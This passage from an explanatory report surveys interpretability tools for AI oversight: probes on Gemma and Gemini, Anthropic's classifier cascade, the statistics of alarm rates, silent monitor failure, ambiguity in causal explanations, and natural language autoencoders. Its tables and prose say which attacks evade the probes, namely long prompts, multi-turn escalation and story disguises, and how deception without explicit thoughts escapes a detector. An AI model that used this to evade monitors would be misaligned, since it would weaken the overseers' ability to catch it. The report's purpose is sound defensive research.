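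They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open-weight models. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get a model past its safety training. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and disguises that the training set didn't contain. One new disguise was a request to repeat a text in capital letters.

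An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on prompts unlike those in training. The researchers had expected an advantage for probes limited to a few of the autoencoder's directions, because such probes would have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns. A probe limited to one direction couldn't even fit the training examples. A probe with about 20 directions did well on prompts like those in training but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

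The researchers also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation. These did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the reconstruction leaves out information about harmful intent. It isn't clear why. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the more successful probe combines many other concepts, or it may have one that the autoencoder failed to find. Either way, a linear probe on the original activations is the better tool for someone who only needs to detect harmful requests.

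A negative result on one task would not prove much alone, but other results support it. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple alternatives could match autoencoders on several probing-related uses. DeepMind's team has reduced its work on autoencoders but still recommends them for exploration, when researchers don't yet know what to look for. In the harmful-intent experiment, the researchers used autoencoders to discover that the harmful and harmless examples differed in trivial ways, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. They could then remove these differences before they misled the probes.

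The team also concluded that it had measured its progress badly. It had improved how accurately autoencoders reconstructed activations for a given number of active directions, but couldn't say how small the error had to be for the tool to be useful. It now recommends proxy tasks, such as suppressing evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5. Researchers can carry these out on today's models to check whether they are getting closer to a goal for future ones. Wiblin, who interviewed the team's Neel Nanda in 2025, summed up Nanda's position by calling the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

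### Probes on production models

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes a prompt. The task is hard because many harmless requests, such as a question about how a famous break-in worked, look similar. Google drew on the findings for the probes it has since put into public versions of Gemini, but the error rates below come from the research probes.

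The table compares a simple linear probe, which averages its score over every token, with the design the researchers selected for further tests. The last column gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted to read and judge the text. They trained neither probe on long prompts.

| Type of input | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
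| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless short questions about security | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn harmful over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
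| Requests disguised as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe misses almost every attack in a long prompt because it averages its scores over all the tokens. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 5, every other token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above zero. A harmful request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 200 gives an average of 2, which raises the alarm. In a prompt of a million tokens, close to the most that Gemini accepts, the same request gives an average of −0.9994, which does not.

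The selected probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute the signal. But a longer prompt contains more windows that might score highly by accident. A related design that relied on the highest-scoring individual tokens caught all the long attacks but raised false alarms on 44 per cent of ordinary long prompts.

Training on long prompts also helps. One design missed 88 per cent of long attacks when the researchers trained it on short prompts and about 1 per cent when they included long ones. Including them made training 22 times as expensive. The researchers had less success with other unfamiliar inputs. The selected probe missed a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns and more than 40 per cent of those disguised as stories. Their methods also did little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

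Overall, the selected probe's weighted error was 2.64 per cent, compared with 2.04 per cent for Flash, with considerable uncertainty in both figures. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run because it reads activations that Gemini has already computed.

### What an alarm is worth

A very accurate probe can still give mostly false alarms if the state it looks for is rare. Take a probe that raises an alarm in 99 per cent of the runs in which a model has a certain state, such as an intention to deceive its user, and in 1 per cent of the runs in which it doesn't. Suppose that the state is present in one run in 1,000. In a million runs, the probe catches 990 of the 1,000 that have the state. It also raises 9,990 false alarms, 1 per cent of the other 999,000 runs. The proportion of alarms that are correct is

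$$\frac{990}{990 + 9{,}990} \approx 0.09$$

or about 9 per cent. An overseer who treated each alarm as a verdict would be wrong about ten times out of eleven, far too often for a belief based on a single alarm to count as knowledge.

The same alarms are useful for triage, that is, for choosing which runs to examine more closely. The probe narrows a million runs to 10,980, which include all but ten of the runs in which the state is present. An alarm raises the probability that the state is present from 0.1 to 9 per cent, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about one in 99,000. Overseers can act on these probabilities as long as a mistaken alarm does little harm, for instance when it only leads someone to read a transcript. Auditors can use natural language autoencoders in the same way, to find leads to investigate.

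A second check can make some alarms much stronger evidence. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it confirms about 980 of the correct alarms and 100 of the false ones, so about 91 per cent of the confirmed alarms are correct. Two probes trained on the same examples would probably share many of their mistakes, so a different kind of check would be better. Without a second check, the original probe would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.011 per cent for 90 per cent of its alarms to be correct. The selected Gemini probe's rate on ordinary short prompts was more than 60 times that.

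The proportion of correct alarms also depends on where people use the probe. In an audit whose prompts bring out the state in one run in ten, 92 per cent of the same probe's alarms would be correct. The proportion would be much lower in everyday use.

Because attacks are rare, Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as much weight as missed attacks when they set the alarm threshold. They gave false alarms on harmless questions about security less weight than either, because occasional mistakes there seemed acceptable.

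They also combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade. If $f$ is the probe's score for a prompt, the system decides as follows:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } f \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask Flash} & \text{if } \tau_1 < f < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } f \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

The two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, determine how often the system uses the more expensive model. When Flash judged about 8 per cent of prompts, the error rate was lower than for either the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty was again large. The researchers also report a cascade that beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost.

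*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that screens conversations with Claude for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger check, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. Because the first probe cannot block an exchange by itself, Anthropic can accept many false alarms at that stage.

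In a trial on real traffic, the complete system flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges, compared with 0.38 per cent for an earlier system. The complete system used less than a fortieth of the computing a single large classifier needed to read all the traffic. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, reports Anthropic's estimate that the system adds about 1 per cent to the computing for Claude Opus 4 traffic. People spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat the system, and nobody found a method that drew answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unprotected model's.

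Those attempts are better evidence about missed attacks than the low flag rate is. A probe that missed every attack would also flag very little, and the stronger check doesn't run on exchanges that the first probe lets through.

### How readings go out of date

A monitoring tool can stop working without any visible fault. Barez and colleagues call this silent failure, and mention slang and text in other languages as inputs that can cause it. The simple Gemini probe still produced a score for every long attack, but nearly all the scores were too low to raise an alarm. A developer who had tested it only on short prompts would have expected to miss about 14 per cent of attacks, and might have taken the lack of alarms on long prompts as a sign that there were few attacks. Developers can detect this kind of failure by continuing to test the probe on newly labelled examples of the inputs the model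 currently receives.

Retraining the model can cause the same problem with familiar inputs. Suppose that a state adds a vector of length 10 to the residual stream along a linear probe's direction, and that the probe raises an alarm above 7. If further training turns the state's direction by 60 degrees, the old probe measures only

$$10 \times \cos 60^\circ = 5$$

and stays silent, although the state is as strong as before. A model trained from scratch is a harder case, because its directions need not correspond to those of the old model at all. The developer would have to train a new probe, which takes little computing if the labelled examples still suit the new model.

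Re-testing old probes works only for states that developers already know about. To look for other changes, they can compare the features of two versions, which researchers call model diffing. One tool for this is a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that covers both versions at once. The researcher runs both on the same text and trains the crosscoder to rebuild the two activations, $h_A$ and $h_B$, from one shared set of strengths:

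$$\hat{h}_A = b_A + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A \qquad\qquad \hat{h}_B = b_B + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B$$

Each feature $i$ has one strength $f_i$ on a given piece of text, but a separate direction in each version, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$. If $d_i^A$ is almost zero and $d_i^B$ is long, the feature seems to be new in version B. If both are long, the two versions seem to share it. When B is a fine-tuned copy of A, the angle between the two directions also gives a rough idea of how far the feature has moved.

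Like any sparse autoencoder, a crosscoder can miss a change in the part of the activation it fails to reconstruct. It also doesn't show whether a shared feature still affects behaviour as it did before, so developers have to test that separately. Barez and colleagues recommend that regulators re-evaluate automated analyses whenever a developer fine-tunes the model. That seems a sensible minimum for any probe used in oversight.

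### Failures nobody has tested for

Kramár and colleagues could calculate error rates because security experts had labelled prompts as harmful or harmless, but no such labels exist for a model's own goals.

Researchers can get around this by giving a model a goal themselves. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues, one group trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other teams who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. The teams used different techniques, so the researchers could compare how well each worked. But a goal that researchers have deliberately trained into a model may leave clearer traces than one that develops unnoticed. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar problem with a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on a test full of such thoughts but fail on a model that deceives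 strategically without them.

Supporters of ambitious interpretability think this problem will remain however many tests developers add. A test shows how a tool performs on the failures its designers thought of. A more capable model could fail in some other way, and only a thorough understanding of its computations would let developers rule that out. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical safety team that examines 30 per cent of a model's computations and finds no mechanism for deception. One may exist in the other 70 per cent, so the team should report which part it examined instead of claiming that the model has no such mechanism.

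Gao has proposed two kinds of test to measure progress towards fuller understanding. A description of a feature should let someone predict when the feature will be active. When researchers say that a set of components produces some behaviour, interventions should show that those components are both necessary and sufficient for it. DeepMind's team accepts that the ambitious approach might succeed with enough time and investment, but would judge it by its results on practical tasks.

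The ambitious argument is right about the limits of testing, but it doesn't show that anyone can obtain the understanding it requires. Even small networks have proved difficult to understand, as an example from Barez and colleagues shows. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained how such networks carry out group operations, a mathematical generalisation of addition. A year later, Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete. A developer who had certified one of these networks using the 2023 account would have unknowingly relied on a partial explanation.

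Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that people can understand the detailed mechanisms of AI systems at all. They write that years of effort have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour, and they blame a mistaken foundational assumption. "Failed" is too strong if it covers results like those on Othello, where researchers predicted how changing a network's representation of the board would affect its moves. Their doubt is more plausible for large language models, which developers are far from fully explaining.

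If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, overseers will have to make do with partial readings. They would still need other protection against failures that nobody has thought to test for, which those readings could miss. Barez and colleagues recommend combining internal monitoring with safeguards that monitor behaviour, and designing systems to fall back on cautious responses when a safeguard breaks down or drifts. Since a probe can fail silently, something else, such as a regular test on fresh examples, often has to trigger the fallback.

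## Whether interventions single out one interpretation

Suppose that an adding network passes every interchange test for a hidden variable $S = a + b$. It then also passes every test for

$$T = 10 - (a + b)$$

as long as the last step of the hypothesis changes from $c + S$ to $c + 10 - T$. Take the earlier swap, with (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 9) as the source. In the source, $S$ is 9 and $T$ is 1. The algorithm that uses $S$ predicts $3 + 9 = 12$, and the one that uses $T$ predicts $3 + 10 - 1 = 12$. They agree on every other swap too, because the new last step reverses the change of label.

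Other relabelings work as well as subtracting from ten. If $a$ and $b$ run from 1 to 10, there are 100 pairs but only 19 different sums. The tests show that the network treats pairs with the same sum alike, so a state copied from a run with 4 and 5 has the same effect as one copied from a run with 3 and 6. Any labels fit this result if each of the 19 groups gets its own label and the last step is changed to match. Interventions therefore establish which states are equivalent without determining how to label them.

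The choice hardly matters for the adder, because $S$ is simpler and anyone with a log of $T$ could work out $S$ from it. It matters more when we use the label to attribute a belief or a goal, as with the chess player who might want to win or to lose. If a chess program computes a number for each legal move and plays the move with the highest, we can't tell by swapping the numbers whether they stand for the chance of winning or of losing. Under Lewis's principle of charity, we would read them as chances of winning if the chosen moves are usually strong, but to apply the principle we have to compare the numbers with the positions on the board, and swapping the numbers doesn't make that comparison.

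A change of labels does more harm when it mixes several variables. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a network that encodes its data as two quantities, $s$ for speech and $m$ for music. A second network could use $s + m$ and $s - m$ instead and reconstruct the data equally well, but changing either of its quantities would alter both the speech and the music. The sparsity penalty in a sparse autoencoder is supposed to rule out such mixtures, since a recording of speech alone needs one active quantity in the first network and two in the second. But Joshi and colleagues point out that several different sparse dictionaries can score about equally well.

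### Several algorithms that pass

Rival explanations can also differ in which states they treat as the same, and relabelling can't reconcile those differences. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such rivals in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

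There are several ways to compute XOR, including these two:

$$(a \text{ or } b) \text{ and not } (a \text{ and } b)$$

$$(a \text{ and not } b) \text{ or } (b \text{ and not } a)$$

The first has an intermediate step, "$a$ or $b$", that gives the same result for every input except two zeros. No step in the second groups the inputs in that way, so the two algorithms are different.

The researchers ran two searches on the network. In the first, they tested every circuit, meaning any part of the network that connects inputs to the output, by running it with the rest deleted. They found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that was consistent with its activations. The circuits had about 536 complete interpretations each on average, or more than 45,000 in all. In the second search, they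 started with two XOR algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could carry the intermediate steps. They found 159 placements of these steps with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. The counts exclude results that differ only by relabelling, such as swapping 0 and 1.

The 159 placements are stronger evidence of a problem than the 45,000 interpretations, because the placements passed the same interchange tests that researchers use to support an interpretation. A circuit that works with the rest of the network deleted is sufficient for the task, but the complete network may not depend on it. Many of the 85 circuits probably overlap, too.

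XOR is unusually easy to explain with many different algorithms, because it has only four possible inputs on which they could differ. However, the number of explanations also grew quickly with the size of the network. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

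Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. The problem may therefore be smaller in language models, which use the same weights for a vast range of tasks and may have less room for redundant mechanisms. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked. They accept that the problem might disappear in large language models, but think anyone who expects this should show why it would.

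### Maps that fit anything

Researchers can make the problem much worse by searching too flexibly. To test for a distributed variable, they use an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap some of the coordinates between two runs and convert the result back into activations. Distributed alignment search normally allows only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require maps to be linear.

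Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. The theorem covers swaps of values that actual inputs can produce, which are the ones researchers normally test. It relies on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no information about the input disappears.
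- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each step of the algorithm a place.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

The assumption about distinct activations almost certainly holds for transformers with random initial weights, if we ignore rounding. The assumption about outputs can fail in theory, but Sutter and colleagues think it is close to true of language models in practice.

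The adding network shows roughly why the theorem holds. Suppose it computes $a + b$ first, but we want to show that it computes $b + c$. The activations from (4, 5, 9) differ from those of every other input, so a complicated enough map can give them a coordinate with the value $5 + 9 = 14$. We swap this coordinate into the run on (1, 2, 3), where our false hypothesis predicts $1 + 14 = 15$. Some activation at that layer makes the network output 15, and we can design the map to convert the altered coordinates into that activation. The test succeeds because we built the right answers into the map, even though the network never computes $b + c$.

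The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that training could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to train one for Pythia, a family of openly available language models. They used texts that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Their candidate algorithm chooses the name using one hidden variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA.

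This algorithm reached 100 per cent interchange-intervention accuracy with non-linear maps on randomly initialised Pythia models of every tested size. These models could not do the task and did not satisfy the theorem's last assumption, so the problem arises in practice in more cases than the theorem covers. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most complex map scored almost perfectly throughout its training. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained, and their scores roughly followed the model's own performance.

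### Findings in random networks

If a method finds an algorithm in a network with random weights, that algorithm is not something the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects results of this kind and takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study. Researchers placed a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using a standard analysis, they found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to respond to the photographs. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. With 1,000 tests and the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 50 will be positive by chance.

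The paper includes a similar demonstration with a BERT model that had random weights. Its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews contained patterns that correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe could predict this to some extent. A correction for the number of tests would probably remove the correlations, but the probe's success need not be a fluke. Even an untrained network usually turns different words into different activations, so its activations contain real information that a probe can use to learn that "dreadful" tends to occur in negative reviews.

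For this reason, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing a result with what the same method finds in randomised networks, as well as with chance. The researcher creates $B$ randomised versions of the network, applies the complete method to each and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised versions that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

Suppose a probe is 80 per cent accurate on the trained network, while its accuracy on 20 randomised versions ranges from 62 to 71 per cent. Then $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one randomised version had reached 82 per cent, $p$ would be about 0.095.

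The choice of which weights to randomise depends on the question. Randomising the whole network tests whether training made any difference. Randomising one block of layers tests whether the result depends on what that block learned, and a partly trained version of the model can show when the result first appeared. Some of these comparisons need at most one extra run of the model, so the compute they take is no reason to leave them out.

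### What each remedy can fix

A comparison with random networks would have exposed the problem with the perfect scores on untrained Pythia models. It helps much less in choosing between the XOR algorithms, because both could score better on the trained network than on any random one and still tie.

Restricting researchers to linear maps blocks the trick behind the theorem, because a linear map is too simple to assign arbitrary values to each input. This restriction is the most direct answer to Sutter and colleagues, but it assumes that models store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence of exceptions. Researchers who use only linear maps may miss a variable that the model uses, but if they allow any map, they can find variables that it doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to set a limit between these extremes. In their experiments, linear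 maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so even linear maps may supply some of the answer.

The restriction doesn't rule out the rival algorithms that Méloux and colleagues found, which already fitted groups of whole neurons. It also doesn't distinguish $S$ from $T$, since a state that increases linearly with one decreases linearly with the other.

Testing on new inputs is a better defence against maps that memorise. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. The same kind of map had done well on new sentences with familiar names, so the test has to vary whatever the map could have memorised. New inputs can also separate rival algorithms, but only if the algorithms disagree on some input outside the original test set. This doesn't help with XOR,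 where every possible input has already been tested.

More varied interventions can eliminate some of the remaining rival explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends them for cases of overdetermination, where a network has several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the same behaviour. A researcher might disable one mechanism and check whether the explanation still predicts the network's behaviour. Running fewer tests can't help, because an explanation that passes all the tests also passes any selection of them. Preferring the simplest explanation may not single one out either, since two explanations can be equally simple mirror images of each other. When several explanations survive, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one.

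However, an overseer may not need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues mention that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. If two accounts of a model agree on what it will do in every situation that matters, an overseer can use either. Joshi and colleagues add that different uses need different amounts of precision. A classifier that separates harmful from harmless prompts still works if someone mixes its variables linearly. Steering needs the right group of directions, and editing one fact without disturbing others needs the individual variables. A thought log probably needs the individual variables too, because it has to record which content the model is representing, and a mixture of two contents would give a misleading entry.

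### Matching the claim to the evidence

Researchers can also avoid the problem by claiming less. Joshi and colleagues recommend describing results using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung hierarchy of causal questions. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. They illustrate the hierarchy with a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
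|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict whether the model refuses? | Someone can recover refusal from this layer | Whether this layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing these activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the change works on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | In this run, where a jailbreak succeeded, what change would have made the model refuse? | This change would have led to refusal in this run | Whether the same change works on other prompts |

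Activation patching is on the intervention rung. It can show that changing a component is enough to change the behaviour on average, but people often then call the component "the" mechanism, which also implies that the behaviour depends on it and that nothing else could produce the behaviour. Researchers can test in both directions, by restoring the component in a damaged run and by damaging it in a normal run. Even these tests can mislead if another part of the network takes over for the damaged component, as the hydra effect shows.

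Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers to see how often claims go beyond the evidence. About half used language that readers could take to mean more than the method had shown, such as saying that a component "encodes" something when the evidence was a patching experiment. This was a pilot study, and the result depends on how they assigned verbs to rungs. They also acknowledge that many researchers may use "encodes" loosely, so the figure is better evidence of imprecise wording than of false findings.

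They also consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for questions about a single run. A developer can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and see whether the model refuses, whereas a doctor can't give the same patient a different drug at the same moment. The developer must specify whether later layers may respond to the change, since this can affect the result. Predicting what the change would do on other prompts is harder, and the rerun doesn't help.

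A developer who matches claims to evidence won't tell an auditor that a model "has no other mechanism for refusal" when the experiments showed only that one direction affects refusal on 500 prompts. Limiting claims this way doesn't rule out any rival explanation.

### Systems with known algorithms

Nobody knows the full algorithm of a large language model, so researchers have to use systems that people designed or already understand to check whether a test rules out all incorrect explanations. In 2017 Jonas and Kording applied standard methods from neuroscience to a microprocessor and failed to work out how it was organised, although they could observe all of it.

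*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compared more than thirty ways of scoring explanations on ten systems, including a simulated gas, populations of predators and prey, the MOS 6502 microprocessor, and a transformer with weights compiled from a known sorting program. Each system had a correct explanation and deliberately broken versions of it. Only scores based on interventions reliably told the correct explanations from the broken ones. Scores based on matching the outputs, or on how well a probe could recover the variables, did not.

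In six further experiments, the researchers broke explanations in subtle ways, and interchange-intervention accuracy detected the problem in only two. This measure checks only the final output, so it can miss errors in earlier steps. It also doesn't test whether the parts of the system left out of the explanation are irrelevant.

The researchers propose a different score, the causal abstraction error. In the notation used earlier for causal abstraction, it is roughly the average distance between the two sides of the equation:

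$$\mathrm{CAE} = \mathbb{E}_i\Big[ D\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}),\ \tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i))\big)\Big]$$

$D$ measures how far apart the two results are, and $\mathbb{E}_i$ is the average over randomly chosen interventions $i$. Some interventions change several variables at once, and others disturb parts of the system that the explanation treats as irrelevant. If they are irrelevant, disturbing them should make no difference. The new score detected all six failures, while versions without the disturbances missed two.

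On most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect a broken explanation, but rare errors take more. If an explanation is wrong in a proportion $p$ of cases, finding at least one error with 95 per cent probability takes about $3/p$ random tests, or three million for an error that occurs once in a million. This seriously limits random testing as a way to check explanations of a model that may behave differently only after a rare trigger.

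The causal abstraction error also tests only the explanation and map researchers give it. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still make a map complicated enough to pass, which is the problem Sutter and colleagues identified. Checks for irrelevant parts make this harder but don't rule it out. A compiled transformer follows its program much more neatly than a trained language model is likely to follow any algorithm, so success on the benchmark is a minimum requirement for a score and doesn't prove that the score will work on a trained language model.

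*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a way to test, without naming the algorithm, whether two models work in the same way. They make variants of each model by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. If the two models share an interpretation, a model's activations should be no more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other model. The score is close to 1 when the method can't tell the two models apart by this comparison, and close to 0 when it easily can.

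They tried this on transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 variants of each. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high. Models with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and a sorting model paired with a counting model averaged 0.01. They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task with Juana and Kristi. Pairs within each family averaged at least 0.73, while pairs from different families averaged 0.13. This fits earlier research, which found one circuit for the task in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models.

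The comparison assumes that a linear transformation can reveal whether two sets of activations are alike, so the same doubts about linearity apply. But it only addresses what counts as the same, which is the kind of question interventions can answer. A developer could use it to check whether an interpretation of a small model is likely to hold for a larger one, though someone would still have to interpret the small model first.

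## Whether tools that put activations into words report the model's states

Two tools that Anthropic published in 2026 automatically put a model's internal states into words. A natural language autoencoder writes a short English description of an activation. The Jacobian lens, which found the unspoken "spider" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, produces a ranked list of single words. A ready-made description can be fluent but false, and the overseers who most need it have no other way to see the state it describes.

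### How the autoencoder learns to write

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build the tool from two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with the activation inserted where a word's vector would normally go. It writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor receives only this text and estimates the activation from it.

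Training reduces the squared distance between the activation $h$ and its rebuilt version:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2\big]$$

AV is the verbaliser, AR is the reconstructor and $z$ is the description. Nobody has to supply a correct description, because training compares only the two vectors.

The verbaliser and reconstructor don't train well if they start as plain copies of the model. The verbaliser has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore gave both a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" there to predict the next words. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor to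 produce the activations from the summaries. Claude wrote the summaries from the text alone, so the verbaliser first learns to write plausible guesses about a model's thoughts.

In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the verbaliser writes descriptions of new activations and receives a higher reward the closer the reconstructor gets to the original activation. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions at the same time. A penalty for drifting too far from the warm-start style helps keep the text readable.

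The researchers measure progress by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Scores are typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reach 0.6 to 0.8 for the finished autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

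### Why a false description can score well

The reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a description that is false or even unreadable. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The finished autoencoders, however, show little sign of a private code, because paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French only slightly lowered the variance explained.

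Readers would at least notice garbled text, but they may not notice an ordinary sentence that is partly false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) raises this concern. Suppose a description mentions that a state responds to "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is choosing to soften bad news. If the two words are enough to locate the activation, the claim about the model's choice adds nothing to the score. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording moved the rebuilt vector. An intervention could distinguish the two claims, because they predict different behaviour.

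*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested how well a reconstructor, standing in for a human overseer, separates true descriptions of activations from false ones. The test used a released autoencoder for the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The reconstructor turned each description into a vector, and the description whose vector was closer to the real activation was selected. This method selected the right description over one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim altered, it selected the original only 60.2 per cent of the time. That result comes from 35 conversations, and its 95 per cent interval, from 47 to 73 per cent, includes the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

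One rival differed only in having "copyright" in place of "trademark". Introducing a falsehood with a change this small increased the reconstruction's error by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees.

The test also assumes that the verbaliser's original description is true. If the verbaliser invented a claim that the test then altered, both versions were false, and the reconstructor would not be expected to favour either. The real figure for true claims could therefore be somewhat higher than 60 per cent. The test covers only claims about the conversation, which an overseer can check by reading it, and not claims about the model's reasoning, which nobody can check this way.

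Invented claims are common in the verbaliser's descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare each claim with the text. For a passage on Korean historical records, the verbaliser correctly identified records of the Joseon dynasty but falsely claimed that the passage named the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". Claims about themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and even the false claims were usually related to the text. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so deletion can't reliably show whether a single claim is true.

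The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while the reconstruction kept improving, which is strong evidence that the training objective alone does not make the descriptions more truthful.

Anthropic's researchers deal with this by reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens. Recurring claims were more likely to be true, but neighbouring activations are similar, so a verbaliser could make the same mistake at each of them. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) is stricter and judges every claim separately.

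In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims in the descriptions produced by an autoencoder for Qwen3-8B. For the last 50 rounds of training, they had another language model reward claims that the text confirmed and penalise claims that it contradicted. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. This method trains the verbaliser to make accurate claims about the text. It is unknown whether the verbaliser also becomes more accurate about the model's reasoning, because the judge could only check claims against the text.

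### Editing a description

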